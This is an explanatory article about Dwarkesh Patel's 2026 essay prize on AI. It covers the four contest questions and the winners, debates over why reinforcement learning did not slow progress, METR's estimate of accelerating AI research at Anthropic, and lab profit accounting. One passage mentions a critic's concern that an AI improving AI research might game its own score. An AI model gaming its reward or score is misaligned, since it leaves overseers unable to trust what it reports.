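# Dwarkesh Patel's $20,000 Blog Prize for Essays on AI

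## What the prize offered and what it asked

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays on open questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Entrants chose one of four questions: why AI progress had not slowed down, how the companies that build AI could make a profit, how a very rich charitable foundation should spend its money to make AI go well, and what countries with no part in the industry should do. More than 600 essays came in, and three won. Patel also hoped to hire a research collaborator from among the entrants.

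Patel moved from India to the United States when he was eight and began recording interviews in 2020, as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. His show is mostly long conversations about AI, science and history. By 2024 TIME was calling it vital listening for people who work on AI. Triggernometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), a guest profile from a British interview show, introduces him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster", and an entrant's blog post, 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?*, calls his podcast probably the leading one on AI and technology in San Francisco. His guest list is better evidence of his reach than this praise. Between February and mid-April 2026 he interviewed Elon Musk, the mathematician Terence Tao, and the heads of the AI company Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). An essay on Patel's blog has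 a fair chance of reaching people who run the companies it is about.

### The money, the rules and the job

*Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $10,000 for first place, $6,000 for second and $4,000 for third, with a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on May 10. Patel promised to publish the winning essay and perhaps the runners-up. The contest was open by April 27, thirteen days before the deadline, when he mentioned it in *More open questions*.

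The rules were short:

- An entrant picks one question and answers it in no more than 1,000 words.
- Each person may enter only once.
- Entrants need no expertise in the subject. Patel wanted people who could learn an unfamiliar topic fast.
- Entrants may use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as GPT or Claude that learn from text and answer in text, to help with research, although Patel had picked questions on which he found their answers unsatisfying.
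- People who do not want the job may still enter, and a win does not guarantee an offer of it.

Patel set no explicit rule on whether entrants could have an LLM draft their essays, and readers later argued about this. He also did not name a panel of judges or publish a scoring scheme. His only advice on style was to skip the usual throat-clearing in opening paragraphs.

Patel called the job the "not-so-secret point" of the contest. He wanted to start answering questions about AI on his podcast and blog as well as asking them, so he needed someone to break the big questions into dozens of smaller ones and work through the rebuttals with him. He preferred someone in San Francisco but would consider remote work, and he promised competitive pay without naming a figure. He asked for essays because he doubted he could identify such a person from resumes.

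Patel also hires through ordinary job advertisements. In January 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast site offered $100 an hour for scouts to help him find guests. He had used a contest before too, offering $2,000 in an earlier YouTube post for the best set of five video thumbnails. He said he would hire the winner of that contest to make thumbnails for future episodes, but he made no commitment to hire anyone through the essay prize.

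### How a language model is made and run

The first two questions require some knowledge of how AI companies build their models. In the field, "labs" means the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

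The first stage of training is pretraining. The lab starts with random weights and runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is large when p is small and falls to zero as p approaches 1. The software then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Every token supplies one such correction, so a thousand-token page supplies a thousand. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it is not yet dependable at carrying out a task.

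Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The lab gives the model tasks that a program or a grader can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and receives a single number, the reward. In the simplest version, called policy gradient, the software makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of worse-than-average attempts less probable. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so the software reinforces each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failed one with a weight of 0.25. The same weight applies to every token in the attempt, including useless detours in a successful one. Because an attempt can run to many thousands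 of tokens and still yield only one number, RL provides far less feedback per token than pretraining.

Inference is running the finished model for users, when its weights no longer change. This stage matters most for a lab's accounts because it brings in revenue as well as costing money, while the lab pays for pretraining and RL before the model earns anything.

Patel divided a lab's computing into pretraining, generating RL attempts, and inference, and noted that the last two are similar workloads because in both the model writes long answers token by token. The model learns from its RL attempts without doing useful work in them, while in inference it does useful work but, at least as of April 2026, did not learn from it. He expected the two to merge in some form. His example was a customer who takes on an AI for a month's trial, gets real work out of it, and then sends the lab a report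 card.

A model can use what a user tells it within a conversation, but it stores that information quite differently from what it learned in pretraining. Patel compares the two for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released openly. The model uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token of the current conversation. It was pretrained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and dividing the total size of its weights by that number gives only about 0.075 bits per token, so the conversation takes about 35 million times as much storage per token. This short-term store is rich and flexible but takes up an enormous amount of memory, and Patel says he does not understand the reason for this trade-off.

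### The four questions

In the first question, Patel asked what a failed forecast had missed. A couple of years before the contest, some people expected AI progress to slow once labs came to depend on RL. One reason was the length of tasks. A task's horizon length is the time it takes, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need. As horizons grow, a model may have to do the equivalent of several days' work before anyone can tell whether it did the job right. If labs still used something like the simple policy gradient method, they would get less feedback per FLOP (one arithmetic operation, the unit of computing work). The other reason was cost. From GPT-4 to o1 to o3, OpenAI had increased the computing used for RL by many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and no lab could repeat that growth right away. A large company can raise its spending from $1 million to $100 million,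 for example, but the same multiple again means $10 billion. Yet progress stayed fast, and Patel thought it might even be speeding up, if the rumors about two new models, Spud and Mythos, were true.

In question two, Patel asked when the AI labs will start to make money. Each model, viewed as a separate company, may well earn back what it cost to train. But Patel estimated that it would stop making money after about three months, so the lab must immediately put the profit into training a bigger, more expensive successor. He also saw a problem if progress levels off and this spending can stop. Rivals can cheaply copy much of a leading model's ability by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Free open-source models would then soon catch up, and customers could easily move to them. Cloud computing companies, by contrast, earn good margins because their customers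 find it costly to leave. Entrants therefore had to explain where profit would come from both while models keep improving and after they stop.

The third question was what entrants would do, and when, if they ran the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a stake in the company OpenAI. When the contest opened, investors had just valued the company at $852 billion, and Patel put the Foundation's stake at $180 billion, a little over a fifth of the total. Even if the stake never grew, the Foundation would have to give away $18 billion a year to spend it within a decade. Anthropic's cofounders had also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Patel thought nobody had a concrete idea of how to spend sums like these to make AI go well. Entrants had to explain how the money would produce results, not just name an important cause.

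In question four, Patel asked what the governments of countries outside the AI production chain should do so that transformative AI does not leave those countries behind. He listed the chain as semiconductors, energy, frontier models and robotics. "Transformative" means AI that changes the whole economy, as industrialization did. His two examples were India and Nigeria. Both have very large workforces, and if machines come to do much of the world's work, the income may go to whoever owns the chips, the power plants and the models. He asked entrants to answer as if they led one of these countries and had to act now.

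Patel had been collecting questions like these for some time, and had posted "Questions about the Future of AI" on April 21, 2025. In the April 27 follow-up, he published more questions that he had kept out of the contest because entries on them would have been harder to judge. He notes that five companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and asks whether the rising value of that capacity will make AI's benefits unaffordable for ordinary people. He also asks how economists should model an economy in which the demand comes from the AIs themselves. The four questions he chose for the contest are also hard to judge. Question one concerns something that has already happened, but judges in 2026 could not check whether a plan for Nigeria or for $180 billion would work, so they had to go by the quality of the reasoning.

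### The winners

Patel announced the results about two months after posting the questions, which puts them around late June 2026. He had received over 600 essays, or up to 600,000 words if most people used their full allowance. He published all three winning essays in full.

First place and $10,000 went to Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity. She answered question three with a plan for the OpenAI Foundation to end the airborne spread of disease. She already had a public profile in her field. In *Bioinfohazards* (2026), a March episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she explained how AI raises the risk of engineered pandemics and presented a scheme to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data.

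Ege Erdil took second place and $6,000 for an answer to question four, in which he recommended familiar pro-growth policies. He co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments and tests for AI coding systems, and formerly worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. He had been a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast for more than three hours in April 2025, a year before the contest. He returned in November 2026 to debate the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

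The third prize, $4,000, went to Michael Li, a master of public policy student at the Harvard Kennedy School who writes the blog Ceteris Paribus on technology, economics and policy. Li answered question two and compared the AI labs to Hong Kong's subway company. Patel said he picked the essay for that analogy but did not know what it would look like in practice for an AI lab. No essay on question one won a prize.

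## Question one: why reinforcement learning did not slow AI progress

By the end of 2025, credible numbers supported both arguments for a slowdown. The first was that long rollouts provide little feedback, and the second was that labs could not repeat their earlier growth in RL compute.

### Few bits from long attempts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quantified the first argument in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured feedback in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so identifying the right one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token of text. It usually learns much less, because it can soon predict a lot from context and from which tokens are common. Ord estimated about 3 bits per token for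 most of pretraining.

He checked this against the size of GPT-4. He assumed the model had about 10¹² weights, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits. He also assumed its training text was about 10¹³ tokens long, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, since it would seem to require perfect learning, and he guessed that two inefficiencies happened to cancel out.

In RL, a grader that reports only success or failure gives the model at most one bit per rollout. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model, which means it writes out long working before it answers. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and an update used about 23,000. Ord therefore took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for the first generation of reasoning models. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million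 tokens. At those lengths, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token in the first case and less than 0.000001 in the second, compared with 3 in pretraining.

Patel had split the problem into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pretraining and one rollout in RL. Ord's figures mostly concern the first factor, since longer rollouts mean fewer samples for the same computing. Patel's addition was that the second factor is also poor for most of training. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, its pass rate. If the training software shows it the right answer, as in pretraining, the model can learn −log₂ p bits. If the software only tells it whether it was right, it can learn at most

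H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, each term contributes half a bit, for a total of 1 bit. At 1%, the first term is 0.066 and the second 0.014, for a total of about 0.08. The model was almost certain to fail, so it learns very little from another failure. For an answer one token long, the two methods compare as follows.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Most bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
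|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Above a 50% pass rate, a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model more information than the correct answer does, so the two methods look about even on a graph with a linear scale. Patel thinks that graph is misleading because going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that starts from nothing therefore spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts carry almost no information.

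Low pass rates also make training erratic. If a model tries each problem eight times with a pass rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The rest of the time, one lucky attempt dominates the update.

A 10,000-token rollout with a 1% pass rate yields 0.000008 bits per token, roughly 370,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining. Raising the pass rate to 50% increases this 12-fold. Lengthening the rollout to a million tokens then reduces it 100-fold, which is why the forecasters worried about horizon length in particular.

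Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less under either method. A grader that awards partial credit can provide more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since it is always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord still expected a millionfold gap to have some effect, and he guessed that it would make models narrower. DeepMind once had a system that could beat any human at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers had not known about, and Ord expected fewer such surprises from models that improved mainly through RL.

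### Computing that could grow tenfold only a few times

The second argument concerns how fast RL computing can grow. OpenAI used about ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, examined how long such growth could continue. The total computing in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so RL could grow much faster than that only while it was a small part of the total.

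OpenAI had published no absolute figures, so Epoch used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in. Ege Erdil, who later took second prize in Patel's contest, had estimated R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. At one tenfold increase every three to five months, RL would close that gap in less than a year. Epoch expected growth in RL computing to fall to about 4 times a year at that point, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow too. But it also said that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case the models could keep improving quickly.

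Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates how much the extra computing improved performance. On OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in RL computing raised the score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. Letting the finished model write 100 times as many tokens before answering achieves the same gain. Using older estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, Ord concluded that RL computing would have to increase about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about a hundredfold increase in pretraining computing.

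Labs could ignore this while RL used little compute. If a lab raises its RL compute from 1% of pretraining to 10%, its total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, an increase of about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity between RL and pretraining in July 2025. In October, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

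Ord had linked these weak returns to the shortage of bits, but a reader pointed out that a constant shortage would not explain them. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computing throughout, its curve on a logarithmic graph would shift right but rise just as steeply. For the curve to be flatter, feedback per FLOP has to decline as training goes on. Ord agreed, and suggested that longer rollouts were part of the reason. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average rollout grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. In that case total computing grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computing allows only 10 times the steps.

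This correction weakens the forecast because labs can respond by limiting the length of rollouts or finding better tasks. The reader expected returns on RL to improve once computing became expensive enough that labs put comparable effort into data. Ord's millionfold figure described how labs trained in 2024 and 2025, but it was an unreliable guide to what they would do next.

### Answers that reject part of the question

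Patel told entrants they could reject the premise. No essay on this question won, so the answers worth testing are ones people published themselves.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress*, doubts that anyone knows how fast models are improving. People can easily tell when a model is less clever than they are, because they catch its mistakes. It is harder to judge a model that is cleverer than they are, because they are the ones making the mistakes and have to rely on subtler clues. GPT-4 looked like a huge advance because GPT-3 was less smart than almost everybody, while GPT-4 was sometimes as smart as a person. Later gains are harder to see, and Goedecke thinks growth in "raw intelligence" may really have slowed.

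Measurements of horizon length do not depend on such impressions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimates the horizon length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. From 2019 through 2025 the figure had doubled a little less than twice a year. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. The jump is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up, but it shows no sign of a slowdown on long tasks, which are what the forecast was about. Goedecke could still be right about raw intelligence, which nobody has measured, but that would not make the forecast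 more accurate.

His other two points are explanations, one of which is that labs get more out of their hardware. He argues that in complicated software, stupid mistakes matter more than brilliant ideas. His example is a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in FP16, a format with so few digits that 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048. Fixing an error like that could plausibly make up for a lot of RL's inefficiency. He has no figures for how much labs gained this way, and doubts that even the labs know.

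Models can also do more for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In late 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic began to complete complex tasks reliably from beginning to end. Goedecke suggests that this may have come from better use of long contexts, familiarity with common tools, or a willingness to keep going. He cites an Apple study in which models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a simple rule and a very large number of moves. When he read their output, he found that the models had worked out that they needed hundreds of moves and declined to try. He guesses that practice on longer tasks taught later models not to give up. If so, the long rollouts took a lot of compute but also produced the improvement, and a model may be able to learn persistence from rather few bits.

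12 Grams of Carbon rejects a different premise of the question, that RL was the main source of progress. The blog attributes far more of the progress to pretraining, which benefited from better data, more stable training, and sparse architectures that use only part of the model for each token. It notes that the jumps to Claude 3.7, Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.2 all came with newly pretrained models. In its view, pretraining limits how capable a model can become, and RL brings the model up to that limit. The blog also gives some credit to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which made the models more useful whether or not they were smarter.

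The first reasoning models are a problem for this account. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 did far better on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. The gain came from training on examples of reasoning, followed by RL, and not from a large increase in training compute. So at least one major advance was not caused by a new pretrained model. For the later models, 12 Grams of Carbon does not separate the contributions of pretraining and RL.

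Ord saw little progress from larger pretraining runs after GPT-4. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 with ten times the computing power, then quietly retired it. But pretraining can improve without getting bigger. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data explained more, mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. This supports the blog's emphasis on data more than its emphasis on architecture, although nobody outside the labs can run the same comparison on their private datasets.

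Patel's formula also makes it hard to treat pretraining and RL as competing approaches. If better pretraining raises a model's pass rate on some tasks from 1% to 50%, each rollout on them becomes 12 times as informative. After the next round of RL, the progress in pretraining would look like a sudden improvement in RL.

### Answers that explain how RL gets by on so little

Ethan Fast argues that RL on a language model resembles supervised learning on attempts that a grader has checked. The algebra supports this in the simplest case, where each success earns a reward of 1, each failure earns 0, and the average reward is not subtracted. Failed attempts then have no effect, and training makes every token in a successful attempt more probable. This is the same update as in pretraining, applied to text that the model wrote itself, so a successful rollout of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 corrections.

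The ceiling on information does not change, though. The model already assigned those tokens fairly high probability, so the new information comes from learning which attempts succeeded. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but the model takes a hundred attempts on average to produce one. That comes to 0.066 bits per attempt, the first term in the formula above.

Fast's comparison does help explain how labs can avoid repeating the same search. Once one model has found successful attempts, a lab can train other models on them with the dense feedback of pretraining. Epoch AI describes two cases. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, then added an RL stage that used less than 1% of the computing used to pretrain the original base model. The resulting model scored about as well as R1 and o1. Microsoft did something similar for Phi-4-reasoning with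 output from OpenAI's o3-mini, and its RL stage used less than 0.01%. A lab can presumably pass successes from one generation of its own models to the next in the same way, so that each starts RL with a higher pass rate.

The resemblance has limits. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduces Beren Millidge as chief technology officer of the open-source model developer Zyphra. Millidge says that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successes works less well than RL. Some other part of RL, perhaps how it uses failures, must therefore improve the result. But 12 Grams of Carbon says that training a small model on a larger model's reasoning works better than running RL on the small model. Both can be true because a stronger model's successes include solutions that the weaker one would almost never find by itself.

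Millidge gave his own explanation in July 2026. He had at first accepted Ord's reasoning and was puzzled that RL kept working so well. A few hundred or a few thousand RL updates can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. Sometimes ten are enough for a clear gain, while ten pretraining updates achieve practically nothing.

According to Millidge, labs still use slight variants of the simple policy gradient method, so they did not escape the problem by inventing a better algorithm. Older RL research had produced more sophisticated tools, such as value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how it is likely to end. A good value function would let a lab get feedback before the attempt finishes, but Millidge says such tools have done worse than the simple method on language models.

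His explanation is that the bits from the two kinds of training carry different information. In pretraining the model has to predict every token, and most tokens in a document have little bearing on whether someone completes a task. In RL, the verdict on a rollout is only about whether the model completed the task. Pretraining therefore provides a weak signal about the task in a lot of noise, while RL provides a small amount of signal with much less noise.

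He compares this with what happens late in a pretraining run, when labs reduce the size of each change to the weights. The model's errors then fall suddenly, because smaller changes average out more of the noise and let the model learn finer patterns. That benefit is spread thinly over everything the model predicts, while RL produces a similar drop in errors concentrated on the tasks that earn rewards, with little benefit to anything else.

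Millidge agrees that RL provides few bits of information, and thinks this explains why earlier game-playing systems needed so much practice. They started from random weights and had to learn everything from their scores. A language model has learned English, arithmetic and a good deal of programming before RL begins, so it may need only a small adjustment. Labs make that adjustment even smaller with mid-training, which is ordinary next-token prediction on text that resembles the RL tasks.

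This account persuasively explains why RL works at all, though Millidge labels it speculative. A verdict concerns only the task, but it does not identify which of 10,000 tokens deserved the credit, so RL has its own noise, which takes more rollouts to average out. The account also doesn't fully answer Patel's question, because longer tasks still require more compute per bit. For progress to stay fast, better pretraining and mid-training must keep the adjustment left for RL small even as tasks get longer. That is plausible, and close to the view in 12 Grams of Carbon, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

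### The pace in late 2026

The best evidence on what happened next comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

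The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

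Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

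Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, so the doubling at Anthropic may not be typical of the industry. Even so, this is far from the slowdown that was forecast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. As Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes it, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80% is too high. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a lab whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

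(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Once he allows for growth in research computing, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops below half.

### What is left of the slowdown argument

By simple arithmetic, a pass-or-fail rollout still provides at most one bit of information. But it was a mistake to infer slow progress from this limit, because a model with good pretraining may need only a few bits, and a lab can reuse successes that took a lot of compute to find.

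The narrow claim about limits on computing also holds up reasonably well, since a lab cannot keep multiplying its RL computing by ten every few months when its total computing grows fourfold a year. But Anthropic's models improved faster without a matching rise in training computing, so progress depended less on training computing than the forecasters assumed. Epoch had allowed for this possibility in 2025. If Tadepalli is right, computing still matters a great deal, but partly through experiments that aren't counted in the final training run.

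Ord's prediction of narrower gains has been the most accurate. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work. The horizon argument may also become stronger later. Its worst case is a month-long project that is judged only once, at the end, which is far longer than the 12-hour tasks on which METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success.

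### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

By November 2026 Patel was arguing that progress would soon speed up much more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away.

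He begins with the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Besides METR's report, he cites OpenAI's finding that the top 10% of its researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These two figures measure how much the labs use AI, which is weak evidence of how much faster their research goes. Only METR's estimate measures the resulting models.

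His main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI is automating only proof, which is one part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a solved conjecture is valuable partly for the theory it leads to. An AI lab mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and will accept one that works even if no theory explains it. Systems that can work through thousands of well-defined problems would therefore be worth more to a lab than to a mathematics department.

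He gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew that attention, its central component, was useful. An AI with enough persistence and knowledge of neighboring fields might have put the pieces together. But the example relies on hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which pieces to combine, and trying every combination would have used a lot of computing power on ones that failed.

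Patel answered his critics later that month. One reader who uses AI at work every day said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about ordinary jobs, and said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He claims that AI research is unusually suited to current models, and that once they automate it, they could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By the end of that year, models would have the general abilities that today's lack.

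Another critic, Cindy Wu, said Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score that captures what a lab wants and that the AI cannot game. The lab needs such a score before it can have AI improve it. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on writing from before 1700. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks, as when the transformer, which researchers built for translation, turned out to work for text and images generally.

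The first of those measures fits poorly with Millidge's explanation of RL, in which predicting text is only loosely related to completing tasks. The others are closer to what Wu wants, but each would take much longer to run, and slow, expensive feedback was the original problem with long-horizon RL. Patel has a better answer on data. If most improvements in pretraining data came from filtering and synthetic text, machine learning researchers made them without expertise in other subjects, and an AI that can do machine learning research could continue the work. But his study with Han covered only pretraining, so it doesn't address who would design the tasks and graders for RL.

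Some researchers expect the speed-up to stop short of what Patel describes. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), written a month before Patel's essay, Nathan Lambert also expected models to be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. But he thought this would make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", because good ideas would become the bottleneck. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a related point in Patel's September discussion. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, it does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because progress is then limited by whatever the model does badly, such as judgment or checking itself.

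METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the report, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation assumes that the speed-up causes further speed-up, which a single doubling cannot establish.

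Forecasters who have followed the evidence closely still disagree. When Patel brought Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo together in late November, Kokotajlo gave an over 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and expected this to happen in 2027. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

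## Question two: how AI labs could make money

AI labs will have to pay for a lot of training before full automation, whichever forecaster is right about its date. Patel's second question was how they could do this and still make a profit. He saw one problem if models keep improving and another if they stop.

### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

The best-known version of the accounting that treats each model as a separate company comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He explained it in August 2025 on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. Amodei imagined a lab that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and takes in $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. The company loses $100 million in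 the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third, even though each of the two models on sale has brought in twice what it cost to train.

The general version takes one line of algebra. Suppose a model costs C to train and earns r × C over the following year, after the cost of running it for users. If the next model costs g times as much, the lab spends g × C on training during that same year. Its profit for the year is

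C × (r − g)

The lab therefore loses money whenever g is larger than r, however good an investment each model is. The table, in millions of dollars, starts from a $100 million model with r = 2 and compares Amodei's tenfold growth in training costs with growth of 50% a year.

| Year | Training, g = 10 | Profit, g = 10 | Training, g = 1.5 | Profit, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
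| 2 | 1,000 | −800 | 150 | 50 |
| 3 | 10,000 | −8,000 | 225 | 75 |
| 4 | 100,000 | −80,000 | 338 | 113 |

With slower growth the lab makes money from the second year on, although its models are no better as investments.

A lab on the faster path can still make a profit if it eventually stops training new models. Suppose it trains nothing in the fifth year and collects $200 billion from its fourth model. Over the whole period it has spent $111 billion and earned $222 billion. But the fourth model accounts for 90% of the spending, so the lab's profit depends almost entirely on that model. If the fourth model earned back only half its cost, the lab would lose $39 billion overall, even though each of the first three earned twice its cost.

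Amodei chose ten as a round number for illustration. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, which suggests that g is somewhat below 4, since computing also gets cheaper. With that g and r = 2, a lab would still lose money every year.

Amodei gave a version of the accounting with steady training costs on Patel's show early in 2026. A lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for serving customers. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. In the terms above, a model that cost $50 billion to train earns $100 billion after running costs, and its successor costs the same, so r = 2 and g = 1. Amodei expected growth in training to slow because extra training brings diminishing returns, and at some point a lab does better to spend the money on something else.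 He attributed losses largely to bad forecasts, because a lab has to order its computing a year or more ahead and loses money if customers then want less than it ordered.

### Why stopping does not solve it

The other problem Patel raises is that r may not stay at 2 when g falls. A lab can charge well above its running costs because its model is better than the free ones, and it keeps that lead by training successors. Suppose progress levels off, and a rival can copy a $10 billion model for $500 million through distillation. The rival profits at any price that brings in more than $500 million above its running costs, and the original lab has to come close to the lowest such price or lose its customers. If the two companies sell similar amounts, the lab earns back about 5% of what it spent, so r drops from 2 to 0.05. Open-source models are even worse for the lab, because anyone with chips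 can serve one without paying for training.

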